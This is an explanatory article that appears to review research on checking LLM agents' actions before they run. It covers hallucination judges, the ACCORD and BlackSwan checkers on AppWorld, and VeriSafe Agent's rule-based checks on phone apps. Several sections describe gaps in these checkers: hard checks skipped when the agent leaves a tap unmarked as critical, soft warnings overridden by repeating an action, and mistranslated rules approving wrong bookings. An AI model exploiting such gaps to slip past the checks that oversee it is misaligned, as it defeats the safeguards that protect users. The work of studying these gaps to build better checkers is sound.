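The judges' precision, recall and accuracy imply that about two thirds of the labelled responses contain a hallucination. The same scores give the approximate false positive rates below.

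| Judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 40% |

Two features of the test make these results look better than a working checker's would be. The judges saw the reference action, which for a proposed tap is effectively the correct answer. Jin and colleagues also reviewed cases that several judges had got wrong, and changed the labels when all the annotators found the judges' answer reasonable. They describe this as a way to improve the labels, but it also raises the measured agreement. Agreement also varied by annotator. On the examples that one annotator had labelled, Gemini 3 Flash still scored 90.7 per cent, while the other six judges scored between 57 and 63 per cent.

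Jin and colleagues then had three of the judges assess screen agents on a shared set of requests. Gemini 3 Flash flagged hallucinations in 57.5 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, 54.5 per cent of GUI-Owl-7B's and 41.3 per cent of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. Seed-1.8, another judge, flagged only 39.0 per cent of GUI-Owl's. After the agents were trained on about 9,000 examples to describe the screen before deciding and review the action afterwards, Gemini 3 Flash's rates for all three fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. Like the rates in MIRAGE-Bench, these apply to requests selected because agents tend to get them wrong.

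### Judging without the outcome

A judge reviewing a finished run can use evidence that a checker lacks, because the checker has to decide before the action runs. Some errors are visible at that point. If a user asks for flights from London to Paris and the agent searches for flights to Berlin, the call contradicts the request. But the invented identifier in the bonding-station query looked like any other identifier until the query matched nothing. A checker can sometimes make up for the missing evidence by running its own read-only query.

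One experiment in AgentHallu comes closer to checking actions before execution. Liu and colleagues showed the judge one more step at a time and stopped as soon as it reported a hallucination. The judge could not use later steps, but it still saw the result of the action it was judging. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 42.7 per cent of hallucinated runs this way, up from 32.7 per cent when it read the whole run at once, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 19.0 to 35.9 per cent. Reading step by step also increased the number of tokens GPT-5 processed from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run.

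The judges in MIRAGE-Bench and HalluClear each assess a single proposed action without seeing its result. However, they receive information that a checker in use does not have. HalluClear's judges receive the reference action, and MIRAGE-Bench's judges receive a prompt specific to each kind of trap, which indicates what sort of mistake to look for.

The step-finding scores require a judge to name the step where an error began, which a checker doesn't always need to do. In the Elsevier run, the judge's answer was wrong because it blamed step 4 for an error that began at step 1. A checker that missed the guess in the plan but stopped the final answer would still have kept the mistake from reaching the user.

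## Read-only queries that test an action before it changes anything

A checker can gather evidence before an action runs. If an agent proposes to cancel an order, the checker can first look up the order number to see whether the order is for headphones or a keyboard. The lookup changes nothing, so an unnecessary one only uses time and computing. Earlier checks such as InferAct, from *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024), and DeAction, from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), judge an action from the agent's history, which may lack the fact needed to reveal a mistake.

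### ACCORD and the search for support

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts with 30 tasks that GPT-5-mini failed on AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the main cause of each failure. In 11 runs, the agent had acted without information it needed. For example, an agent asked to delete a payment card from every app may delete it from one and never check the others. In another 10 runs, the agent had the information but overlooked it.

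ACCORD, released in June 2026, pauses the agent before each write. AppWorld labels every function by its type of web request, which makes writes easy to recognise. GET requests return information, while POST, PUT and DELETE requests change something. For environments without such labels, Jiang and colleagues have a language model classify every function once as a read or a write, from its name and description. A write that the model misclassifies as a read would run unchecked, and the checker might call it while gathering evidence.

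A second model then receives the task, the agent's history and the proposed code. It quotes every explicit constraint in the task, such as a recipient or an amount, and compares each one with the history or with the result of a new query. It also looks for unverified assumptions, such as which of two people called John the user means. It rejects the write only if an observation conflicts with it. If the evidence is inconclusive, its instructions are to "default to APPROVE". After a rejection, the software removes the failed attempt from the agent's history, adds a note on what to look up, and lets the agent try again.

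Oh and colleagues consider confirmation a weak test. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. Suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation lists the user, Ana, Ben and Carla. The agent proposes to request $30 from each of the three guests. A checker looking for support for this action finds a receipt for $120 and four names on the invitation, and $120 split four ways is $30. But Ben had messaged that he couldn't come, so only three people ate, and Ana and Carla owe $40 each.

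ACCORD's checker might find Ben's message if it treats attendance as an unverified assumption and searches the user's messages. But its instructions don't require it to look there, and the invitation seems to settle the question.

### How BlackSwan tries to refute an action

In BlackSwan, the system that Oh and colleagues propose, the model that drafts a write must look for evidence that the write is wrong before it runs. This search has three stages.

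1. **Expect.** The model states what the write would accomplish. For the dinner, it might write that everyone else who attended will receive a request for an equal share of $120. The statement covers only this write, so other unfinished parts of the task don't count against it.
2. **Suspect.** The software lists every variable and function call in the proposed code, including parameters left at their default values. The model names up to five specific ways in which its statement could turn out to be false, and links each one to an item on the list. The prompt suggests five kinds of failure: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, an existing condition that changes the outcome, and a mismatch with the words of the task.
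3. **Test.** The model tries to settle each suspicion from the agent's history or with new read-only queries, up to 50 per check. The software refuses any query that would change something. Each suspicion ends up confirmed, dismissed or deferred. Deferred is for doubts that no available query can settle, usually because they depend on what happens when the write runs.

For the dinner bill, the suspicions and verdicts might look like this.

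| Suspicion | Query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the invitation didn't come | Search the guests' messages | Confirmed, because Ben cancelled |
| The final bill was not $120 | Open the receipt | Dismissed |
| The user has already requested the money | List recent payment requests | Dismissed |
| The payment service will be down | None can settle it | Deferred |

The software withholds the write if the verdict on any suspicion is "confirmed", and otherwise runs it. Ben's message is therefore enough to stop the three $30 requests. The model then drafts a new write with the message in its context, asking Ana and Carla for $40 each, and this draft goes through the same three stages.

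The rule leaves two gaps. A deferred suspicion never blocks a write, however serious it is, and after three redrafts the latest draft runs even if the model has just confirmed a suspicion about it. The three-redraft limit keeps the agent from getting stuck, but for a payment an operator would probably prefer the agent to stop and ask.

Both systems also treat the agent's final answer as a write, so in the bonding-station case they would have checked the claim that quality was excellent before it reached the user.

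Oh and colleagues describe an AppWorld task, much like the dinner one, in which a user asked the agent to disable the phone alarms for work meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails, and disabled two alarms. ACCORD's checker searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings, and let the agent finish. With BlackSwan, the model searched for phrases such as "reschedule" and "cannot make", in case someone had used different words, and found a third cancellation titled "Skip this time?".

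In another task, the user asked whether they had returned a crescent wrench that month or the month before. The agent searched the names of returned products for "crescent wrench", found none, and proposed to answer no. ACCORD's checker had a record of the user returning a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" in April, but approved the answer because the name didn't contain the phrase. With BlackSwan, the model looked the product up in the shop, which listed its type as "crescent wrench". More return records would not have helped ACCORD's checker, since it already had the relevant one. Both cases are single runs that the researchers picked as illustrations.

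### Why the model lists its suspicions first

BlackSwan's model must finish its list of suspicions before it makes any new query. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that raises and checks doubts in the same step tends to raise only doubts that look easy to resolve. They compare the fixed list to preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses before they collect data. The model must also give a verdict on every suspicion, so it can't skip the difficult ones.

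The idea comes from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for testing scientific claims. In that system, the model that designs each test sees the names and descriptions of a dataset's columns but none of the values. BlackSwan restricts its model less. The model has already seen the agent's whole history when it lists its suspicions, including whatever led to the proposed write.

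Other research suggests that language models tend to look for confirmation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment from 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to test. In all eleven configurations, models proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. Prompts to consider counterexamples or opposites raised the share of rules they discovered from 42 to 56 per cent. Those figures match the averages for the six configurations in which the model reasoned at length before answering. The other five averaged about 19 per cent with or without the prompts.

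A test that fits the guess can still refute it. If the guess is "three even numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers in increasing order", then 6-4-2 fits the guess but breaks the rule. Similarly, a checker that sets out to confirm the guest list may come across Ben's message.

### Results on AppWorld

AppWorld agents write code that calls the apps' 457 functions. After each task, automatic tests, eight on average, check what the agent changed, and the task counts as completed only if every test passes. The 417 tasks in the harder "challenge" set require apps that don't appear in the training tasks.

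The table shows the share of challenge tasks completed by agents running Qwen3.5-27B. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt.

| Agent | Demonstrations | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, as published | Not stated | 69.8% | – |
| ACCORD, reimplemented | 1 | 63.5% | 55.0% |
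| ACCORD, reimplemented | 3 | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| BlackSwan | 1 | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The main comparison, BlackSwan's 84.7 per cent against ACCORD's published 69.8 per cent, mixes two experimental set-ups. Jiang and colleagues' agent scored 63.1 per cent without a check, so ACCORD added 6.7 points in their tests, while BlackSwan added 26.3 points to a lower baseline. Jiang and colleagues had not released any code by late September 2026, so Oh and colleagues wrote their own version of ACCORD and filled in the missing details. For example, they allowed the checker five rounds of queries, and it ran out of rounds in only 9 of 2,916 checks. Their version scored higher than the published result with three demonstrations in its prompt and lower with one. BlackSwan leads by 21.2 points when both methods use one demonstration, and by 12.8 points over ACCORD's best score.

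The agents also differ in ways unrelated to the direction of the search. BlackSwan's software makes the agent read a function's documentation before calling it, and has the model match the words of the task to the functions each app offers. Oh and colleagues isolated the effects of direction and timing by varying only those two, with the model's thinking turned off.

| What the checker looks for | Doubts listed before testing | Doubts formed while testing |
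|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the write is wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence that the write is right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for contrary evidence added 5.6 points when the model listed its doubts before testing, but made almost no difference when it formed them while testing. This supports the argument for listing doubts in advance, but the two choices together account for only 9 points. Even the weakest version beat the unchecked agent's 48.0 per cent by almost 25 points, so most of BlackSwan's gain seems to come from what all four versions share, such as the pause before each write, the extra queries and the rules about documentation. Some of it may also come from differences between BlackSwan's basic prompt and the unchecked agent's.

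In a similar breakdown for ACCORD, the check itself accounts for even less of the gain. Jiang and colleagues also tell the main agent to explore the apps and inspect their contents before acting. With GPT-5-mini, those instructions alone raised the share of challenge tasks completed from 42.0 to 60.4 per cent, and adding the checker raised it to 62.6 per cent. On AppWorld's easier "normal" set, the checker contributed more, raising the score from 72.0 to 78.0 per cent. Having the model review and refine its own writes, with no instruction to query the apps, lowered the score on both sets.

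### Other models and an online shop

Oh and colleagues repeated the challenge tasks with four more models, all with thinking on and one run each.

| Model | No check | ACCORD, reimplemented | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 34.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

BlackSwan helped every model, but the strongest one least. ACCORD helped only MiniMax M2.7, and Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that confirming checks suit some models and not others. The reimplementation may be part of the reason, because Jiang and colleagues found that ACCORD raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 73.4 to 84.2 per cent on the same tasks.

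On WebShop, a simulated online store where each task ends with a purchase, BlackSwan raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38.1 to 50.8 per cent with thinking off. The checking prompts for this test included facts about the shop, such as that every task was written for a product in the catalogue. That fact could stop the model from giving up on a product after a few failed searches, but an agent in a real shop couldn't assume that the shop sells the product it is looking for.

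### What the extra checking costs

With thinking on, BlackSwan generated 1.5 to 6.4 times as many tokens per challenge task as the unchecked agent, depending on the model. When Oh and colleagues included the price of the text the model read, the total cost was 2.3 to 9.4 times as high. Every query sends the long history back to the model, so reading accounts for much of the cost. Reusing stored computations for repeated text would lower it, but the figures don't account for such reuse.

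With Qwen3.5-27B and thinking on, a challenge task cost about 4.7 cents without a check, 13 cents with ACCORD and 45 cents with BlackSwan. BlackSwan added 40 cents per task over no check and completed 26.3 more tasks per hundred, so each additional completed task cost about $1.50. That is cheap compared with a payment to the wrong person, but expensive for a reminder that the user can correct in a few seconds.

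BlackSwan rejected 54.4 per cent of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4 per cent. Nobody labelled the rejected actions as right or wrong, so the two systems' false positive rates are unknown. After a rejection, the agent gets new evidence and can try again, so a rejection is less disruptive than in a system such as SeerGuard, which ends the task.

The final action of each task gives some indication of whether the rejections were justified. BlackSwan rejected that action in 20.7 per cent of the tasks that failed and 2.9 per cent of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8 per cent of failures and 4.1 per cent of successes. BlackSwan's rejections of final actions therefore indicated real problems, though they did not lead to a successful repair in the failed tasks.

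The difference may be partly due to which apps the checkers queried. In 53.1 per cent of ACCORD's failures, the checker made no query to the app in which the error occurred, compared with 11.3 per cent for BlackSwan.

### Ambiguous requests and missing actions

Queries can't settle what the user meant. Suppose Ben did come to the dinner, but arrived late and had only a drink. The apps may record what he ordered, but not whether the user wants him to pay an equal share. BlackSwan's instructions tell the model to defer a suspicion based only on another interpretation of the task, so the agent would act on its own interpretation. Oh and colleagues report that the same unresolved doubt can come back with each new proposal and require more computation. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a reason to ask the user.

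A check on proposed writes also has trouble catching omissions, which are required changes that the agent never makes. If the agent asks Ana for $40 but forgets to ask Carla, the request to Ana is correct and there is no request to Carla to check. Omissions were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues studied.

BlackSwan checks for omissions when the agent tries to end the task. The prompt tells the model to identify which parts of the task are not yet done, rather than how the final action could go wrong. The model goes through the user's words one by one and compares them with the actions so far. This check runs at most twice per task. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. It also made 39 per cent fewer changes with wrong values and 26 per cent fewer unrequested changes than ACCORD.

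These checks also depend on separate functions for reading and writing. When the agent tried to send Mark's password, a query could have revealed that Mike's chat was still open, but only if the chat program had a function that reported which chat was open. On an ordinary screen, the same kind of click may open a page or submit a form, so a checker can't identify which clicks are safe to use as queries.

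### Why task success is indirect evidence

A rise in completed tasks doesn't measure how many hallucinated actions a checker caught. Suppose 100 tasks fail, and each contains two wrong writes. A checker that stops one of the two in every task has a recall of 50 per cent, but all 100 tasks still fail. If each task instead contains one wrong write, a checker with the same recall could prevent 50 of the failures.

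Success can also rise for reasons other than catching errors. The queries return facts that help with later steps, and a second draft may be better even if the first contained nothing invented. The check at the end of a task finds missing actions, which aren't hallucinated ones. And when BlackSwan does stop a wrong write, the mistake may have come from a calculation error or a misread instruction rather than an invented fact.

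Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, show that an agent can end up with more correct beliefs but complete fewer tasks. They built three small simulated environments where they could check each of the agent's beliefs against the truth. The agent, running GPT-4o mini, could use a step to query one belief instead of working on its task. Their method, EnvProbe, chose what to query partly by how uncertain the agent said it was. In the tool-use environment, the agent using EnvProbe ended with 43.1 per cent of its beliefs correct and completed 20.5 per cent of its tasks. Without the uncertainty score, correct beliefs rose to 48.8 per cent but completed tasks fell to 8.2 per cent. Song and Cai attribute this kind of trade-off to the steps that queries take away from the task.

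BlackSwan's agents had no such tight limit on AppWorld, so getting better information was less likely to keep them from finishing their work. Measuring recall there would still require labeling every proposed write as right or wrong and recording what each wrong one was based on. The counts of wrong values and unrequested changes come closest to measuring it, because they record bad writes that took effect, but they don't distinguish an invented amount from a miscalculated one.

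## Phone actions checked against logical rules

Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea built VeriSafe Agent for phone apps in 2025. The system sets the conditions for a correct action before the agent starts, whereas BlackSwan has a model search for faults each time the agent drafts a write operation. In VeriSafe Agent, a language model translates the user's instruction into logical rules once. Code inside the app then reports the state that each proposed action would produce, and an ordinary program checks that state against the rules.

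### Three rules for one booking

In Lee and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to reserve a table at restaurant R before 7 pm, and to do nothing if none is available. The model turns this request into one rule for booking, one for success and one for when there is no table.

1. Booking: `RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve`
2. Success: `Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = True) → Done`
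3. No table: `RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available ≠ True) → Done`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow points from the conditions to what they allow. `RestaurantInfo`, `ReserveInfo` and `ReserveResult` are state predicates, which are statements about the app that are true or false at any given moment. Each contains constraints, which compare a variable such as the time with a fixed value, and is true only if all its constraints are true. `Reserve` and `Done` are objectives. A rule with several conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion is a Horn clause.

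Every variable starts out undefined, and a constraint on an undefined variable is false. This applies even to "available ≠ True", so the no-table rule can't end the task before the agent has looked for a table.

A correct booking goes as follows.

| Event | State the app reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for R | name = "R" | `RestaurantInfo` becomes true |
| The agent selects today at 18:00 | date = Today, time = 18:00, available = True | `ReserveInfo` becomes true |
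| The agent taps "Reserve" | – | Both conditions of the booking rule hold, so the tap goes through |
| The restaurant confirms | success = True | The success rule holds and the task is done |

Suppose the agent opens the page of restaurant S by mistake. The app reports the name "S", which makes `RestaurantInfo` false, and the agent gets a warning. It ignores the warning, selects 18:00 today, finds a free table and taps "Reserve". The tap would pass every existence test, but the checker blocks it because `RestaurantInfo`, a condition of the booking rule, is still false.

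### Soft and hard feedback

The warning about restaurant S is an example of soft feedback, which the agent receives whenever a proposed action makes a state predicate false. The talk slides *VeriSafe Agent*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, give another example. A user wants to fly from Seoul to Hong Kong on 4 November and return on 9 November, but the agent selects 11 November for the return. The checker sends back the message "Return date should be Nov. 9th, but found Nov. 11th".

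Soft feedback is only advice, so if the agent proposes the same action again, the checker lets it through. This is because a predicate may be false at a normal intermediate step. For example, an agent that has to buy three apples may need to add them to the basket one at a time, and the condition "quantity = 3" is false after the first and the second.

Hard feedback applies to critical actions, the ones that directly achieve an objective, such as tapping "Reserve". The agent marks these actions itself, as its prompt instructs. The checker allows a critical action only if every condition of the matching rule is true. Otherwise, it lists what is missing and blocks the action, however often the agent repeats it.

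The agent also receives a roadmap, whether or not its last action passed. The roadmap restates the rules in plain language and marks the conditions the agent has already met.

### Code that reports a tap's effect in advance

Developers list the app's states and variables, then attach triggers to the code that runs when someone presses a button. For instance, when the agent presses the search button, a trigger intercepts the press, reads the text in the search field and reports it as the restaurant's name. The button's code runs only if the action passes the check. Some results, such as the restaurant's reply, aren't available until after the action runs, so the app reports them then. Lee and colleagues estimate that this work takes 5 to 10 lines of code per state.

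Developers also decide how much detail to report, since too much causes false alarms and too little lets some violations go undetected. For example, a shopping app could report each line of a delivery address as the agent types it, or wait until the agent submits the whole address.

The method therefore works only in apps whose developers cooperate. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) describes a phone-agent checker that instead reads records of the system's state. Android provides these records without requiring administrator rights, but they are harder to obtain on a closed system such as iOS.

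If the chat program reported which chat was open, a rule could also have stopped the misdirected password in *MIRAGE-Bench* by requiring the agent to have Mark Johnson's chat open before sending his password.

A value that the instruction doesn't mention is harder to check. If the user didn't say how many guests there would be and the agent books for six, no rule covers the number, so the booking passes the check.

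### Accuracy on 300 instructions

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe on 300 instructions, each paired with a complete run of actions. The run carries out the instruction correctly in 150 pairs. Of these, 125 come from LlamaTouch, a public set of mostly simple tasks in 18 phone apps, with an average of 5.67 steps. The researchers wrote the other 25, which are harder tasks with several constraints or branches. These average 19.16 steps, and the longest has 40.

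They made the 150 wrong pairs by keeping the runs and changing the instructions. For example, they paired a run that looks for top-selling books with an instruction that asks for newly released ones.

| Version of VeriSafe, using GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 94.3% | 17 of 300 |
| With memory | 98.33% | 5 of 300 |

The memory holds state predicates from earlier successful translations, which narrows the model's choices. With memory, the false positive rate was 2.7 per cent (4 of 150 correct runs) and the false negative rate was 0.7 per cent (1 of 150 wrong runs), so recall was 99.3 per cent. The F1 scores in Lee and colleagues' slides imply that three of the five errors were among the 50 pairs based on the harder tasks.

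The better result applies only when the memory already contains suitable predicates for the instruction. For a new kind of request, 94.3 per cent is more realistic.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o review each action before it ran, a method they call reflection. On the harder tasks, reflection wrongly flagged 60 per cent of the correct runs. False alarms accumulate over a long run. If they are independent, a 4.7 per cent chance of one at each step gives a 60 per cent chance of at least one over 19 steps. VeriSafe avoids most of this accumulation because it translates the instruction once and then only compares values. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o at both reflection and translation, so the gap may have changed since 2025.

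The recall figure needs more caution than the false positive rate. Each wrong run in the experiment contradicts a detail stated in the instruction, and a competent translation will include such details. An agent's own mistakes may not contradict any stated detail, as when it books for six people although the instruction gives no number. The recall figure measures how well VeriSafe detects a mismatch between an instruction and a run, and the share of an agent's natural errors it would catch could differ.

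The researchers had no source code for the commercial apps in LlamaTouch, so they annotated the screens by hand with the relevant states and the changes each action would cause. This gave the checker careful reports of the interface state. The test doesn't cover faults that a developer's trigger could have, such as reading the wrong field or missing a second button that does the same thing.

### Feedback on the harder tasks

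In a separate experiment, M3A, an agent that also runs on GPT-4o, completed 10 of the 25 harder tasks without feedback. The researchers then reran the tasks with each checker attached. VeriSafe corrected 9 of the 15 failures without memory and 13 with it, for totals of 19 and 23 completed tasks. Reflection corrected none, whether it reviewed actions before or after they ran.

Some of the gain comes from guidance rather than from catching errors. In one task, the agent had to upvote a comment on Reddit. Without feedback, it kept switching the upvote on and off because it didn't detect that it had already voted. When the roadmap showed that the upvote condition was met, the agent finished the task.

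Lee and colleagues attribute the two remaining failures to unusual app designs. One clock app, for example, expects hours, minutes and seconds as a single string of digits, so feedback about separate values didn't help.

VeriSafe also needs less computation than reflection on long tasks. Reflection calls a model for every action and uses about as much computation as the agent itself. Most of VeriSafe's computation goes into the translation at the start, and that amount grows only slightly as instructions become more complex.

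### Where a model still decides

The program that evaluates the rules is deterministic, but it relies on three judgements by models. The first translation comes from GPT-4o, which may write different rules for the same instruction from one run to the next. After observing this variation, Lee and colleagues tried running the whole check several times and taking the majority verdict. On the 50 pairs from the harder tasks, this raised accuracy to 96 per cent without memory and 100 per cent with it.

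Voting removes occasional errors but not a mistake that most translations share. Suppose a user asks to book a table for today, and three of five translations leave out the date. The majority will then approve a booking for tomorrow. Acar and Goldweber (2026) studied this problem in *Safe Autoformalization*, using 20 security-critical properties at Amazon Web Services. Choosing the most common translation produced an unsafe rule in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent when a model picked the translation most consistent with the rest.

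The alternative method orders the candidate translations by logical strength. A rule that requires R, today and a time before 19:00 is stronger than one that requires only R and a time before 19:00, because every booking that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A rule is safe to enforce if satisfying it guarantees what the user wanted. A safe rule may block good bookings if it is stronger than necessary, but it won't approve bad ones. The method chose a safe rule in all 20 cases. Its proof of safety assumes that the model judging whether one statement follows from another never accepts a false claim, so the method still relies on a model, but at a different step.

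Another weak point is that the agent itself marks which actions are critical. If it taps "Reserve" at restaurant S without marking the tap as critical, the strict check doesn't run. At most the agent gets soft feedback, which it can override by trying again. An agent that misreads the screen may also misjudge which tap completes the booking. Developers could reduce this risk by marking the buttons for payments, bookings and messages as critical in the app's code.

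VeriSafe also uses a model to compare text, because a user may write "January 1st" where the app shows "Jan 01". An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning. The checker treats texts *a* and *b* as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their vectors **a** and **b**,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

reaches a threshold of 0.7. This value hardly varies when the same texts come up again, so randomness is a minor concern. The trouble is that similarity isn't identity. Two branches of one restaurant chain, or two people with the same surname, might exceed the threshold. An exact comparison would be safer for account numbers and other identifiers.

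### How a wrong rule approves a wrong booking

Suppose the model translates the restaurant request but leaves out the time:

`RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, available = True) → Reserve`

The agent selects 20:00 today, when a table is free, and taps "Reserve". Every condition of the rule is true, so the checker approves a booking that the user had ruled out. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for tool calls, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Here, running the program again on the same rule gives the same wrong verdict.

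The kind of mistake determines whether the checker allows too much or too little.

| Condition on the time | Table at 18:00 | Table at 19:00 | Table at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| time < 19:00 (correct) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| time ≤ 19:00 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| time < 07:00 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The last mistake is the easiest to notice, because the agent can't make any evening booking. But an omitted condition causes no error message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise points out that if the translation of a security policy drops a condition, a checker that runs later can't recover it.

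A wrong rule can cause an agent to replace a correct action with a wrong one. If the model had written 11 November in the rule for the flight back from Hong Kong, the checker would have rejected the agent's correct choice of 9 November, returned feedback to change the date, and then approved a ticket for the wrong day.

The restaurant rules also have gaps. The model assumed the user meant today, which is a natural reading, but the user didn't say which day. The no-table rule is satisfied as soon as the agent finds one unavailable time before 19:00. If 18:00 is full and 17:30 is free, the task counts as done even though the user could have had a table.

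### From Planetarium to current models

For some years, the best-known evidence on translation errors came from planning. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to describe a planning task so that a program called a planner can find the steps. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could write the problem file from a plain-English description.

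The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. The benchmark converts the model's file and a correct one into graphs, fills in any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. It therefore accepts equivalent ways of writing the same problem.

GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of its files, and 94.4 per cent of the files described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. For example, if the user wants the red block on the blue one and the model writes the reverse, the file is valid and the planner finds a plan, but the plan builds the wrong tower. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 with extra training, described the right problem in 34.2 per cent of its files.

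Misunderstood requests caused some errors, but many others arose because the models added object types that the domain file didn't define. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these added types. The researchers suggest that the models were recalling versions of these puzzles from their training data.

These results are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still cite them in their 2026 survey as evidence that specification is the bottleneck. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 60 Planetarium problems per run and let them revise their files up to twice after automatic feedback.

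| Model | Correct, no worked example | Correct, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The revisions explain little of the improvement, since Opus 4.7 was already right on 96.7 per cent of first attempts without an example. The sample doesn't seem to have been especially easy either, because gpt-4.1-mini was right on only 18.3 per cent of its first attempts.

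Many phone instructions contain quantities and durations, and it is less clear how well the models handle these. On planning problems with numbers or time, the files produced by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference file in only 6.7 to 25 per cent of cases. A match requires the same facts and the same optimisation target, so some of the files that did not match may still have been acceptable.

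Planetarium's descriptions are also tidier than the requests people make. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their video game testing company. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 per cent of the goals correctly.

Half of these goals could not be expressed with the available objects and predicates, so the models should have declined them. Each model nevertheless wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45. The same problem arises in VeriSafe if a user asks for a quiet table and the app has no variable for noise. A translation that leaves out "quiet" will look complete, and the checker will approve a table regardless of how noisy it is.

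Access rules are closer to what an action checker enforces. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated 714 sentences about who may do what in a health-record system and other software. With Qwen3.8-27B, the translations were faithful for 95.7 per cent of the sentences, including those with minor problems such as a slightly too general name. Only 77.0 per cent had no problems. A name that is too general can matter a great deal in a permission, because it may give someone more access than the sentence allows.

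### Checking the translation

VeriSafe checks its rules in two ways before the agent starts. A program tests their form, including whether each value has the right type, so it would reject a rule that compares a restaurant's name with the number 100. Then one model translates the rules back into plain language, and another compares the result with the user's instruction. If they differ, the first model has to revise the rules.

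Checks of a rule's form miss most errors in its meaning. Habib and colleagues used 120 rules that named too broad a resource, such as a patient's whole record where the sentence mentioned only the medical identifier, and structural tests from their earlier system found 11 of them. Writing well-formed rules is also no longer much of an obstacle. In *ActPlane* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent wrote rules that compiled for all 607 written policies, and only two needed a second attempt. Models and people still had to review the rules to check whether they matched the policies.

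Translating the rules back gives a better test. Habib and colleagues' version found 26 of the 31 sentences with serious errors. It sent about 75 sentences, 10.5 per cent of the total, to a person for review, so roughly two thirds of the reviews were unnecessary. These results reflect both back-translation and the system's fixed checks. Two of those checks look for the most common error, in which the model records a permission only as a statement about what contains what.

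A weak model may be unreliable at this comparison. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 planning files by hand, they found that gpt-4.1-mini had judged 13 correctly. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. VeriSafe's comparison is simpler because both texts are in plain language, but translating the rule back into plain language can lose detail. If the model translates "time ≤ 19:00" as "by 7 pm", comparing that with "before 7 pm" may not reveal that the rule also allows 7 pm itself.

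*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* adds a coverage check, which looks for at least one formal rule for each requirement in the text. For the restaurant request, it would look for a condition for the name, the time and the instruction to do nothing if no table is free. The check would detect that the condition for the time was missing, but not that it specified the wrong time.

The user could also check the rules. Before the agent starts, the phone could display "Restaurant R, today, before 19:00" and wait for the user to tap to confirm. This would take a few seconds per task and let the user correct the assumption that they meant today, which comparing the rules with the original instruction cannot settle. The phone should display the exact values from the rules, because a model's paraphrase could hide an error.

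## What can be proved when the model is non-deterministic

VeriSafe's rules stay the same once the agent has started, but the agent's actions can differ from run to run. Given the same instruction and the same screen, it may tap "Reserve" in one run and "Back" in another. It is therefore hard to prove what an agent will do, and much easier to prove which actions the software around it will allow.

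### Where the variation comes from

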